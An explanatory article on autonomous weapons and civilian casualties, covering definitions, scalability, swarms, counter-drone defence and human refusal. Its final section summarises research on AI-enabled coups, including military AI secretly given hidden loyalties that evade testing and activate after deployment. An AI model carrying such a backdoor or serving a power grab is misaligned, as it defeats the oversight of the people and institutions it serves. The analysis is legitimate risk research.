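# Automated violence against civilians in war: how it could cause mass casualties, and which norms and safeguards could limit it

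## What automated violence against civilians means

Automated violence against civilians is the killing or wounding of civilians in war using systems whose software helps find, select or strike targets. These systems range from drones that soldiers fly by video link to munitions that search an area on their own and attack whatever matches a stored description. They also include software that only proposes people or buildings for others to attack. The main worry is that enough of these systems might let a small group kill civilians in numbers that once required an army of willing soldiers. It is uncertain how far law, military practice or engineering could prevent this.

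Weapons that strike without a person firing them have existed for more than a century. States agreed on limits for automatic contact mines at sea in 1907. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own and arguably meets today's US definition of an autonomous weapon. Present use is still fairly narrow. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, found that militaries typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. But the ICRC also sees these practices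 becoming less restrictive as armed forces bring artificial intelligence into targeting, develop swarms and widen the kinds of target they are prepared to attack with autonomous weapons.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into a sequence of steps often called the "kill chain". The US Air Force lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by the service's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later (*Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000).

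In simplified form, an attack has five steps. A person or machine first finds a possible target, and then identifies it by establishing what or who it is and whether the law permits an attack on it. The third step is the decision to attack this target now, with this weapon. The fourth is the strike, and the fifth is an assessment of what the strike did, including whom it killed. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats the process as a function of command that requires the commander's oversight. Automation changes who or what performs the steps under that oversight, as the table shows for four kinds of system.

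| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous weapon | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A person, through the camera | A person or software | Software, in intelligence data | Software, through sensors, in an area a person has set |
| Identify | A person, sometimes with software's help | A person, with software that recognises and tracks objects | Software proposes, a person checks | Software matches sensor readings to a target profile |
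| Decide | A person | A person selects the target or target group | A person approves or rejects | A person decides to activate the weapon; software selects the specific target |
| Strike | A person | Software may time the shot or steer the final approach | A separate weapon and its crew | Software triggers it |
| Assess | A person | A person, if the video link survives | A person, with or without software | A person, afterwards |

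A remotely piloted drone is the simplest case. An operator controls it throughout, even when software steadies the flight or highlights objects on the screen.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target or target group that a person has selected, though software may do much of the other work. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets by hand on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight path even after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security. In this kind of last-stage guidance, software steers a drone to a target a person has chosen during the end of its flight. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back.

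Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave approval to a person. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected fighters. These systems are not weapons themselves, but they can supply targets for any weapon, including a bomber with a human crew. The person is formally in charge but may accept the machine's recommendations without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

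A person decides to activate an autonomous weapon and sets where it will operate, for how long, and what it will look for. After that, no person picks the individual target. The weapon "selects" a target in a technical sense, which means that its sensors register heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings fit a stored profile. Some advocates of these weapons speak of the machine's "decision", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects that usage because it holds that the decision to carry out the attack always belongs to a human.

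### Where the definitions differ

The two most influential definitions of an autonomous weapon are almost the same. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The previous version said "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new one still defines an operator as a person. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention after activation. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view and notes that it is shared by governments, campaigners and scholars who agree on little else.

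The ICRC and US definitions differ in several ways, most clearly on mines. A mine explodes when it detects a presence or a touch, with no further human involvement, so the ICRC counts it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The US directive does not apply to mines. The US definition depends on whether an operator has to do anything more. The ICRC adds that the user does not know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, because a general profile triggers the strike. This lack of knowledge is the feature that matters most for civilians, since a commander cannot weigh the harm of a particular strike without those details.

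A third difference concerns the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense defines the semi-autonomous category at length, while the ICRC's paper does not use it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The US directive counts these as semi-autonomous if procedures maximise the chance that the missile's sensor will find only targets an operator selected. Under the ICRC's test, at least some of these missiles could plausibly count as autonomous, because what they hit depends on what the sensor finds.

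Under the American definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets unaided, but semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to attack only what a person has selected. Many modern drones fit both descriptions. The US company Anduril's Altius can reportedly run an entire mission alone, yet the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on whether to attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act. That seems right, but it means that a change of orders or settings can move a weapon from one category to the other without any outward sign.

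Under the Department of Defense's fairly strict reading, a person can "select" a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank wherever it may appear. This distinction can be hard to apply. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack. Negotiators under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have leaned towards a wide reading of autonomy. Under their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets.

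Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is too broad for most purposes. It groups together landmines, missile interceptors and armed drones, and taken literally it would even include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. They accept that this breadth is useful for setting basic norms about human control. But the category alone is little help in assessing the risk of civilian deaths, because a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts vehicles in a town may both be autonomous weapons and yet pose very different dangers to civilians.

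A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they watch and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. Writers use these phrases inconsistently. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, whereas the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes them as on the loop. The US term for a weapon that attacks by itself under a supervisor who can halt it is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon", and such a weapon still counts as autonomous.

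### Swarms, dual-use technology and mass casualties

A drone swarm is several drones that share information and adjust to one another to reach a common goal. A hundred drones flying separate preset routes are a salvo rather than a swarm. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a person may have selected the target group. The ICRC describes a difficulty particular to swarms, emergent behaviour, in which the interaction of many machines can produce results that nobody programmed into any one of them. A commander may be able to forecast those results only as probabilities.

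Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Computer vision, for example, can help a driverless car detect pedestrians or a weapon detect vehicles. *Warfare* explains that the underlying technology is very similar, even where the training data differ. Companies that improve the civilian product therefore advance the military one to some extent, even if they don't mean to.

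"Mass-casualty" has no agreed threshold, and casualties include the wounded as well as the dead. In emergency medicine, a mass-casualty event is one with more victims than local services can treat, so ten wounded people may qualify in a village but not in a capital. In war, it is also unclear whether to count single attacks or a series of them. A force may kill a hundred people in one strike on a crowded building or in a hundred small strikes over a month. Automated systems could produce either pattern, and a definition limited to single events would miss the second. It is therefore often sensible to count casualties by campaign, meaning all the attacks that one force carries out with the same kind of system under the same orders.

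The law does not work with a number either. Three rules of the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, matter most here:

- Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians as such.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
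- Precautions are the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, to choose means that spare civilians, and to cancel an attack that proves unlawful.

The number of civilians killed therefore does not by itself determine whether an attack is lawful. An attack that kills many civilians may be lawful if the military advantage is great enough, even though deliberately killing one civilian is a violation.

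### Three routes to mass harm

Civilians can die in large numbers because someone wants them dead, because someone with a lawful aim does not care enough about them, or because something goes wrong. The machines may be identical in all three cases, but the people responsible differ in what they wanted and knew, so different kinds of safeguards could help.

In a deliberate attack, civilians are the intended target. A commander might order drone pilots to attack people who are taking no part in the fighting, or activate weapons with a target profile that includes civilians. Because the system works as its users intend, more accurate sensors and better testing would not protect civilians and could well make the killing more efficient. Protection has to come from people who refuse to take part, from suppliers or states that withhold the means to attack, or from the fear of punishment.

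Indifference is harder to recognise because the stated aim is legitimate. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate such a weapon where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, even if the commander sincerely wants to hit only soldiers. The same carelessness can occur when a person is involved at every step, for instance when an officer spends a few seconds approving each target on a long list generated by software.

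Unintended harm comes from failure. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Its list of possible causes includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking, failures in the interaction between operator and machine, and unforeseen situations. Testing and technical limits can help most with this kind of harm.

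Error and indifference are hard to tell apart. The same directive requires designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the goals of the mission, not as reducing them to the lowest level possible. Every armed force makes some such trade-off. But once commanders know roughly how often a system strikes the wrong people and keep using it unchanged among civilians, it is difficult to describe the next wrong strike as an accident.

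In most of the harm to civilians that investigators have documented so far, people flew the drone, approved the target or ordered the bombardment. Even in the July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where software reportedly picked the precise object to hit, operators had first directed the drone to the station, according to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarised. The main exception is mines, which need no operator. Armies have used them with far fewer restraints than other such weapons, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

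## How casualties grow with the number of machines

When a person has to fly each drone or approve each strike, a force can attack only as often as its operators can manage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons remove this limit. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder 2017), he drew a comparison with Google, which can serve a billion users without a billion employees. Its software repeats the same steps for each user, and the company buys more computers when demand grows. Russell said killing can grow in the same way once software can carry out attacks unaided.

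Computer scientists call this property scalability. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell described it as the ability to do a thousand times as much with a thousand times as much hardware.

If no weapon needs an operator, a shortage of operators can't limit the number of attacks. This part of the argument is true by definition, but it doesn't show that a handful of people could launch any number of weapons. People still have to fund, build, store, maintain and transport the machines, and this work also grows with the size of the arsenal. Russell's claim about small groups therefore depends on how far factories and automation can reduce that labour, which is an empirical question.

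Russell accepts that autonomy adds little to small attacks. Russell told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, because pilots are currently more effective. Autonomy becomes necessary only when an attacker wants to use tens of thousands of drones. The argument therefore applies mainly to those who can get that many weapons, which for now probably means states and the groups they supply.

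Large numbers of machines also have to be coordinated. Under central coordination, one controller, a person or a computer, receives reports from every machine and sends each its instructions, so the controller's work grows with every machine added. Under distributed coordination, each machine follows a few simple rules and adjusts to what the others do, like starlings in a flock, so adding a machine creates little extra work. In a study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) identified the exchange of information among more and more drones as the main limit on the size of a swarm.

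How the machines are coordinated affects who can stop an attack that endangers civilians. A central controller can see the whole operation and call it off. If the machines coordinate among themselves, a commander has to rely more on limits set in advance, such as a boundary or a time at which every machine stops.

A simple salvo of drones can also kill many people without coordination of either kind. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn cited Intel's displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, as a sign of how easily swarms can expand. But according to the longer study, the thousand or so drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics followed a program and did not communicate with one another. Displays like that are better evidence about launching many drones at once than about swarming.

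### A simple model

A short formula helps to separate the things that determine how many people die:

**Expected deaths = machines launched × share that arrive × share of those that strike a person × deaths per strike**

Suppose a force launches 1,000 machines. A quarter of them arrive, half of those strike a person, and each strike kills one person. Expected deaths are then 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 125.

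These are round numbers for illustration, not a forecast. The first share fits a report by Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, that 75% of some types of drone made today never reach their targets. The second fits Russell's remark to Crowder that a weapon of this kind would be good enough for an attacker if it worked half the time.

Different safeguards reduce different factors. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

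| Factor | Safeguards that could reduce it | Example | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines launched | Limits on production and sale; legal bans; people who refuse to take part | 200 instead of 1,000 | 25 |
| Share that arrive | Air defence; built-in limits on where and for how long a weapon operates | 10% instead of 25% | 50 |
| Share that strike a person | Warning and shelter; target profiles that exclude people; human approval of each strike | 20% instead of 50% | 50 |
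| Deaths per strike | Smaller warheads; rescue and medical care | 0.5 instead of 1 | About 63 |

Because the factors multiply, several modest safeguards can together prevent many deaths. Halving all four factors would cut expected deaths from 125 to about 8. Autonomy mainly raises the first factor, the number of machines an attacker can use. A thousand piloted drones with the same success rate would also be expected to kill 125 people, but the attacker would need many more pilots. Requiring a person to approve each strike affects two factors, since it limits how many machines a force can use and gives someone the chance to reject a civilian target.

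The formula is too simple in at least two ways. First, its factors affect one another. If defenders can stop at most 750 machines, 250 out of 1,000 get through, as in the example. But if attackers send 2,000, then 1,250 get through and expected deaths rise to 625, five times as many for twice the machines. Deaths can also grow more slowly than the number of machines, because people take shelter once an attack begins and several machines may go after the same person.

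Second, an average can hide very different risks. If each machine succeeds or fails independently, the death toll in the example will usually be between about 105 and 145. If instead the defence stops either every machine or none, and fails one time in four, the average is still 125, but one attack in four kills 500 people and the others kill no one. A software fault shared by every machine can produce the same all-or-nothing pattern.

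Scale also matters in lawful attacks. Kallenborn pointed out on the Future of Life Institute podcast that even a very small error rate can produce many errors across 10,000 drones. If each drone made one strike, a system that was 99% accurate would still make 100 wrong strikes.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn's study of "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms" makes the fullest case for treating some swarms as weapons of mass destruction. These swarms both move and select targets without human control. The US government alone has used 20 definitions of weapons of mass destruction, so Kallenborn instead considered why governments separate these weapons from others. He found three reasons: how much harm they do, the moral objection that they can't spare civilians, and the unusual way they cause injury, for example through disease or radiation.

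Kallenborn argues that fully autonomous drone swarms meet two of three criteria for a weapon of mass destruction, and that two are enough. The first is the amount of harm, where any swarm can pass any threshold because its owner can always add more drones or bigger munitions. The second is moral objection, which Kallenborn applies only to fully autonomous swarms, because software could not reliably tell civilians from fighters and, in his view, would not be able to in the near future. He considers a swarm whose targets are chosen by people morally no different from other long-range munitions. No swarm meets the third criterion, which concerns how a weapon kills, because swarms use ordinary bullets and explosives.

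The argument about harm doesn't by itself distinguish a swarm from other weapons, because a large enough pile of rifles or artillery shells would also pass any threshold. A swarm differs in that one decision might release all of it, so the argument depends on Russell's point about operators.

Kallenborn's argument about discrimination is partly out of date. It relies on a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to 50 years, and computer vision has improved a great deal since. Better cameras don't solve the study's harder examples, which depend on context: a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and an enemy soldier may be so badly wounded that attacking him would be unlawful. Kallenborn also accepts that the danger depends on where a commander uses the weapon, and that warships on the open sea are much easier to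 recognise than fighters in a town. The Modern War Institute article's phrase "inherently indiscriminate" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it seems fair for populated areas.

Kallenborn expects such swarms to be highly effective at causing mass casualties, particularly among civilians, who have little protection, and warns that a state could use them for genocide. But they would be a poor deterrent. A deterrent works only if the adversary believes the threatened attack will succeed, and many kinds of defence exist against drones. Researchers at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Nuclear weapons are a far more reliable deterrent because there is little defence against them. The limited strategic use of swarms may be one reason for states not to build them.

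In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons that have "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or to the others on the list. Kallenborn quotes this text but dates it to 1946. A 1977 General Assembly resolution, which the Mexican lawyer Viveros Álvarez quotes in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), uses almost the same words. It covers future weapons that "might have" comparable characteristics, instead of those that "have" them, so it is a little more open to weapons that nobody has yet used.

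Today's swarms are far too small to kill as many people as an atomic bomb. By Kallenborn's figures, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 90,000 and 146,000 people. With the shares used in the model above, an attacker would have to launch at least 720,000 machines to kill 90,000. The best-known American test, in 2016, used 103 small unarmed drones.

Matching the destructive effect of chemical or biological weapons is an easier test, perhaps too easy. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, a biological toxin, and Kallenborn observes that a handgun would qualify by that standard. A more sensible comparison is with chemical attacks that kill hundreds or thousands, which a large armed swarm could plausibly match. But the UN wording is only about destructive effect, so it makes no difference whether software or people choose the targets.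 It therefore doesn't support Kallenborn's distinction between autonomous swarms and other swarms.

Viveros Álvarez tries to reintroduce the question of discrimination by citing two judges of the International Court of Justice who held that weapons of mass destruction can't be confined to military targets. But both judges were dissenting, and one was referring to weapons that could "kill millions" in a single use. Viveros Álvarez also argues that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones, so any swarm of that size would be indiscriminate. That is probably true of controlling each drone individually, but it is less clear when a commander confines the swarm to an area without civilians.

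Labelling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would have limited legal effect. The treaties on outer space and the seabed forbid states to place such weapons there, so they would cover swarms, but neither restricts drones over a city. Viveros Álvarez concedes that the label would bring no immediate restriction, but hopes that stigma would discourage states. Some evidence suggests that stigma can matter. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% would favour it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. It is unknown whether the public would react the same way to drones.

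### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

Most people who know the scalability argument probably learned it from "Slaughterbots", a short film that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017 and Russell presented at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. In the film, a company's chief executive shows off tiny drones that recognise a face, fly to the person and kill with a small explosive charge. The company boasts that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city, and unknown attackers soon use the drones against politicians and activists. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views.

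Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film *Slaughterbots* good propaganda but a poor argument in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article for *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that its plot depends on four assumptions: governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. He noted that the US government was already working on many ways to stop small drones, and that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film.

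Scharre conceded that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already everywhere. He saw this as a reason against a ban, which could not remove what anyone can buy. In the interview with Crowder, Russell had drawn the opposite lesson from chemical weapons, which are also easy to make. The treaty against them, with the help of chemical companies, keeps large quantities off the market. The two agreed more than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both thought no one could control small numbers of crude weapons. They disagreed about whether governments needed a treaty to keep large numbers from being built and then leaking out.

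In January 2018, the film's makers responded in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Russell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) that a small anti-personnel drone, the American Switchblade, was already in mass production. They noted that the terrorist group ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough to buy millions of small autonomous weapons if a black market in them existed. On defences, they cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940–41. Few governments have had a stronger motive to find countermeasures, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British defences were no more than 1.5% effective.

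That comparison is a good reason not to assume that a defence will be ready when a country needs it. But nine months is a short time, and defenders have now had years to work on drones. The point about ISIS holds only if there is already a large supply for someone to divert.

Both positions have since proved partly right. Governments mass-produce small armed drones, but for use on the battlefield, and people still fly most of them. Three years after the film, a critic replying to the online forum essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be developing such weapons publicly. The critic took this as a sign that they were "really not so easy or useful".

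Choussat revived the case in July 2026. On a battlefield, software has to distinguish enemies from friends and cope with camouflage and decoys, which is why armies still rely on pilots. Someone who wants to kill civilians at random can ignore these problems, so a weapon too crude for an army could be good enough for a massacre. Choussat believes that ethics and military priorities now hold such weapons back more than engineering does, and predicts that cheap swarms of thousands will eventually be available to anyone, whether in 5, 10 or 15 years. Choussat also disagrees with Kallenborn about deterrence, expecting weak states to want swarms because they could threaten a whole city without nuclear weapons.

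Critics replied that people who don't care whom they kill already have simpler and cheaper means. They also doubted that terrorists could manage an operation on this scale, which would take skilled engineers, repeated testing, a lot of money and a long time hidden from the intelligence services looking for them. Some thought that weak states would keep swarms mainly to deter invasion and would have little reason to use them first. Others argued that precise drones could spare civilians whom artillery would have killed.

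These replies are fairly convincing about terrorists acting alone, but weaker about a state, or a group that a state supplies, because it could obtain finished weapons without developing them in secret. Choussat's timing is also open to doubt. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that cheap attack drones usually can't hunt for targets themselves and depend on more expensive scouts. This finding comes from a front line, where targets hide, and may not apply to a crowded street. Still, it suggests that the last step to the weapon in the film will take longer than Choussat allows.

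### Defending a city

Much of this disagreement is about how many drones a city's defences could stop. Defenders can use radio jamming, nets and other barriers, guns and missiles, interceptor drones, and laser or microwave weapons. Together these can now stop most of the drones in a large raid, at least when the drones are the long-range type. Warrior Maven's *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations, Cost Efficiencies*, an article on a defence news site, relays Gulf states' own reports that they intercepted 80–90% of attacks in early 2026. Those governments have reasons to overstate their success.

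Defence can also grow with the threat, though Russell and colleagues seemed to doubt this in 2018. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and its capacity has since grown about eightfold, according to the trade journalist Butterworth-Hayes, who thinks defenders may soon be able to overwhelm swarms with large numbers of their own drones. If so, the share of drones that get through could stay low even as attackers launch more. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) argues that defenders need enough interceptors for months of fighting, and that simple technological fixes probably won't be enough.

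No current defence can guarantee that every drone aimed at a city will be stopped. Russia launched as many as 942 long-range drones at Ukraine in a single day in March 2026, according to Warrior Maven. If defenders had stopped 90% of them, 94 would still have arrived, each able to kill far more than one person. How many get through depends heavily on preparation. *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO forces shot down only four. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones, told the magazine that defenders must expect hundreds or thousands of drones and accept that they can't stop all of them.

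Cities are also harder to protect than military bases. A base is small and its commander can control who enters, while a city has people nearly everywhere. Defenders therefore have to consider what their own fire will hit. Shaan Shaikh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Cipher Brief that the right interceptor depends partly on location and the risk of collateral damage (*The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares*). In practice, governments can strongly protect selected places such as power stations, hospitals and government buildings. Elsewhere, they can stop some of the attacking machines, warn people and give them shelter.

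All these figures come from attacks with fairly large drones flying to fixed points. Nobody has yet attacked a city with thousands of small autonomous drones that search for people, so there is no interception rate for the case Russell and Choussat fear most. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who took the film's threat seriously, urged governments in November 2017 to pay for research into defences early, so that factories could produce them quickly when needed.

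## Human refusal as a limit on mass killing

Interceptors and shelters help only once an attack has begun, but the people needed to carry out a mass killing can prevent it by refusing. Human Rights Watch relied on this idea when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its statement, published by Common Dreams as *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), warned that such weapons would lack the human qualities that serve as legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians.

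The argument has four steps:

1. Killing civilians in large numbers has required the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of those people refuse, delay, desert or tell outsiders.
3. Machines can do the work of the people who might refuse, and they obey.
4. Fewer people can therefore order and carry out more killing.

Historically, mass killing has usually required many people to take part. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people participated in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. But technology had reduced the number of people who must knowingly kill long before anyone built an autonomous weapon. Twelve men flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. More than 100,000 others worked on the bomb, but most of them had no reason to refuse because they didn't know what they were building.

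### How often people refuse

The best-known evidence on step 2 is discouraging. Christopher Browning's 1992 book *Ordinary Men* studies Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. In July 1942 the battalion received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish town. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept over the order and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to a passage quoted in the LitCharts guide to the book, one man stepped forward, and ten or twelve others followed after Trapp protected him from an angry captain. The rest of the battalion killed about 1,500 people.

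More men dropped out after the shooting began, but Browning estimates that perhaps 10%, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. He emphasizes conformity in explaining why so few refused, since a man who stepped out had to do so in front of his comrades. Fear of punishment doesn't explain it, because in 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment that defendants said was inevitable.

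In this case refusal made mass murder somewhat harder to organise but did not stop it. By Browning's count, the battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 people and force 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Its officers worked around reluctance by asking for volunteers in small shootings and leaving much of the killing in the largest ones to outside units. The men who only guarded a cordon or cleared a ghetto while others did the killing felt hardly any responsibility.

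Browning compares the battalion with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to another person. Two-thirds of them obeyed to the end when they could only hear the victim. Obedience fell to 40% when they could see and hear the victim, and to 30% when they had to force the victim's hand onto a shock plate. But almost all volunteers obeyed when they did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks. Browning acknowledges that the experiments do not match Józefów closely, since the volunteers were assured that the shocks would do no lasting damage.

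Still, these results suggest that automation could weaken refusal even where it leaves many people involved, because a technician who charges batteries or loads a map has only a supporting task, far from the victims. Some of Browning's policemen who would not refuse openly spared people in hiding when nobody was watching. Secretly sparing people is harder when a machine carries out and records every step.

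Milgram also found that 90% of volunteers stopped when others in their group refused first. Refusal can therefore spread if people see it, which helps explain why Trapp's protection of the first man mattered. A few operators at separate screens would have less chance to influence one another.

People who don't refuse to take part may still tell others what happened. In 1969 Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to members of the US Congress about the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, which he had heard about from men who were there. Automation doesn't remove every such witness. Israeli intelligence officers who approved software-made targets in Gaza later described the work to journalists. But a smaller staff includes fewer potential witnesses and is easier to select for loyalty.

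### When armies turn against rulers

Soldiers seem more likely to hold back when the victims are their own fellow citizens. Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, gave the example of Egypt in a *Guardian* article of autumn 2026, which Formosa Deportiva republished. In early 2011, crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square demanded that President Hosni Mubarak resign. In Roth's account, his fall became certain when the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters. With autonomous weapons, there would have been no such reluctance, and Mubarak might have stayed in power.

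Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, examined 40 cases of this kind between 1946 and 2014. In each, a mostly peaceful movement demanded that a dictator or regime go, and the police had failed to contain it. They classed the army's first response as repression (large-scale violence against the protesters), a loyalty shift (declining to use such violence, or openly siding with the opposition) or a coup. Their case list gives these totals:

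| Army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 |

Armies failed to defend the ruler in 21 of the 40 cases, and the ruler fell within a year in 19 of those. This supports step 2 much more strongly than Browning's battalion does. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that defections by security forces raised a protest campaign's chance of success by 60%, according to E-International Relations' review of their book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Neither result proves that defection caused the ruler's fall, because generals may abandon a ruler they already expect to lose. An obedient army also didn't guarantee the ruler's survival, since rulers fell in 12 of the 19 cases where the army did shoot.

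Egypt is a weaker example than Roth suggests. Croissant and colleagues classify the events of 2011 as a coup because the generals removed Mubarak and took power. In July 2013 the army ousted his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. The next month, police and soldiers killed at least 817 people, by Human Rights Watch's count, while clearing a protest camp held by Morsi's supporters in Cairo's Rabaa Square. The army did show restraint in 2011, but that depended on what the generals wanted at the time. Croissant and colleagues distinguish defection, which is a decision by the military as an institution, from desertion by individual soldiers on moral grounds. In Beijing in 1989, some soldiers fraternised with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them and the army killed hundreds.

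Rulers already try to get rid of people who might refuse. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) explains that a force strong enough to crush an uprising is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Many dictators respond by giving commands to relatives, members of their own ethnic group and others who would lose everything if the regime fell. After uprisings in 1991, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with kin and members of loyal tribes. Such units may fight badly against a foreign army, but Chin and colleagues argue that loyalty matters more than skill against unarmed crowds.

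Rulers can find willing killers without machines, but machines could reduce the number they need. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 soldiers to put down an uprising but can trust only 2,000 to shoot. The ruler will probably fail. If one person can supervise ten machines that each do a soldier's work, the ruler needs only 1,000 of those 2,000, and can succeed even if every other soldier refuses. Automation therefore weakens refusal most in large armies with few committed loyalists, which is where refusal has worked best.

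### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that anyone seizing power has needed other people, including soldiers to use or threaten force and officials to keep the state running. Those people can refuse, and the prospect of refusal deters attempts. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to stage a coup in an established democracy.

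Two of the paper's three main risks directly involve automated forces. A head of state or senior commander could openly replace personnel with systems that obey only that leader. Or someone who helps to build military AI could give it a secret loyalty that the army's tests don't detect and that takes effect only after deployment. The third risk is that a few people gain sole access to powerful AI for tasks such as planning or cyberattacks.

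Davidson and colleagues don't think a plotter would have to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units didn't intervene. Their scenario is therefore easier to reach than full automation, although the remaining human soldiers could still resist. Holding power after the first day would also take much more than weapons, so they discuss replacing officials as much as replacing soldiers.

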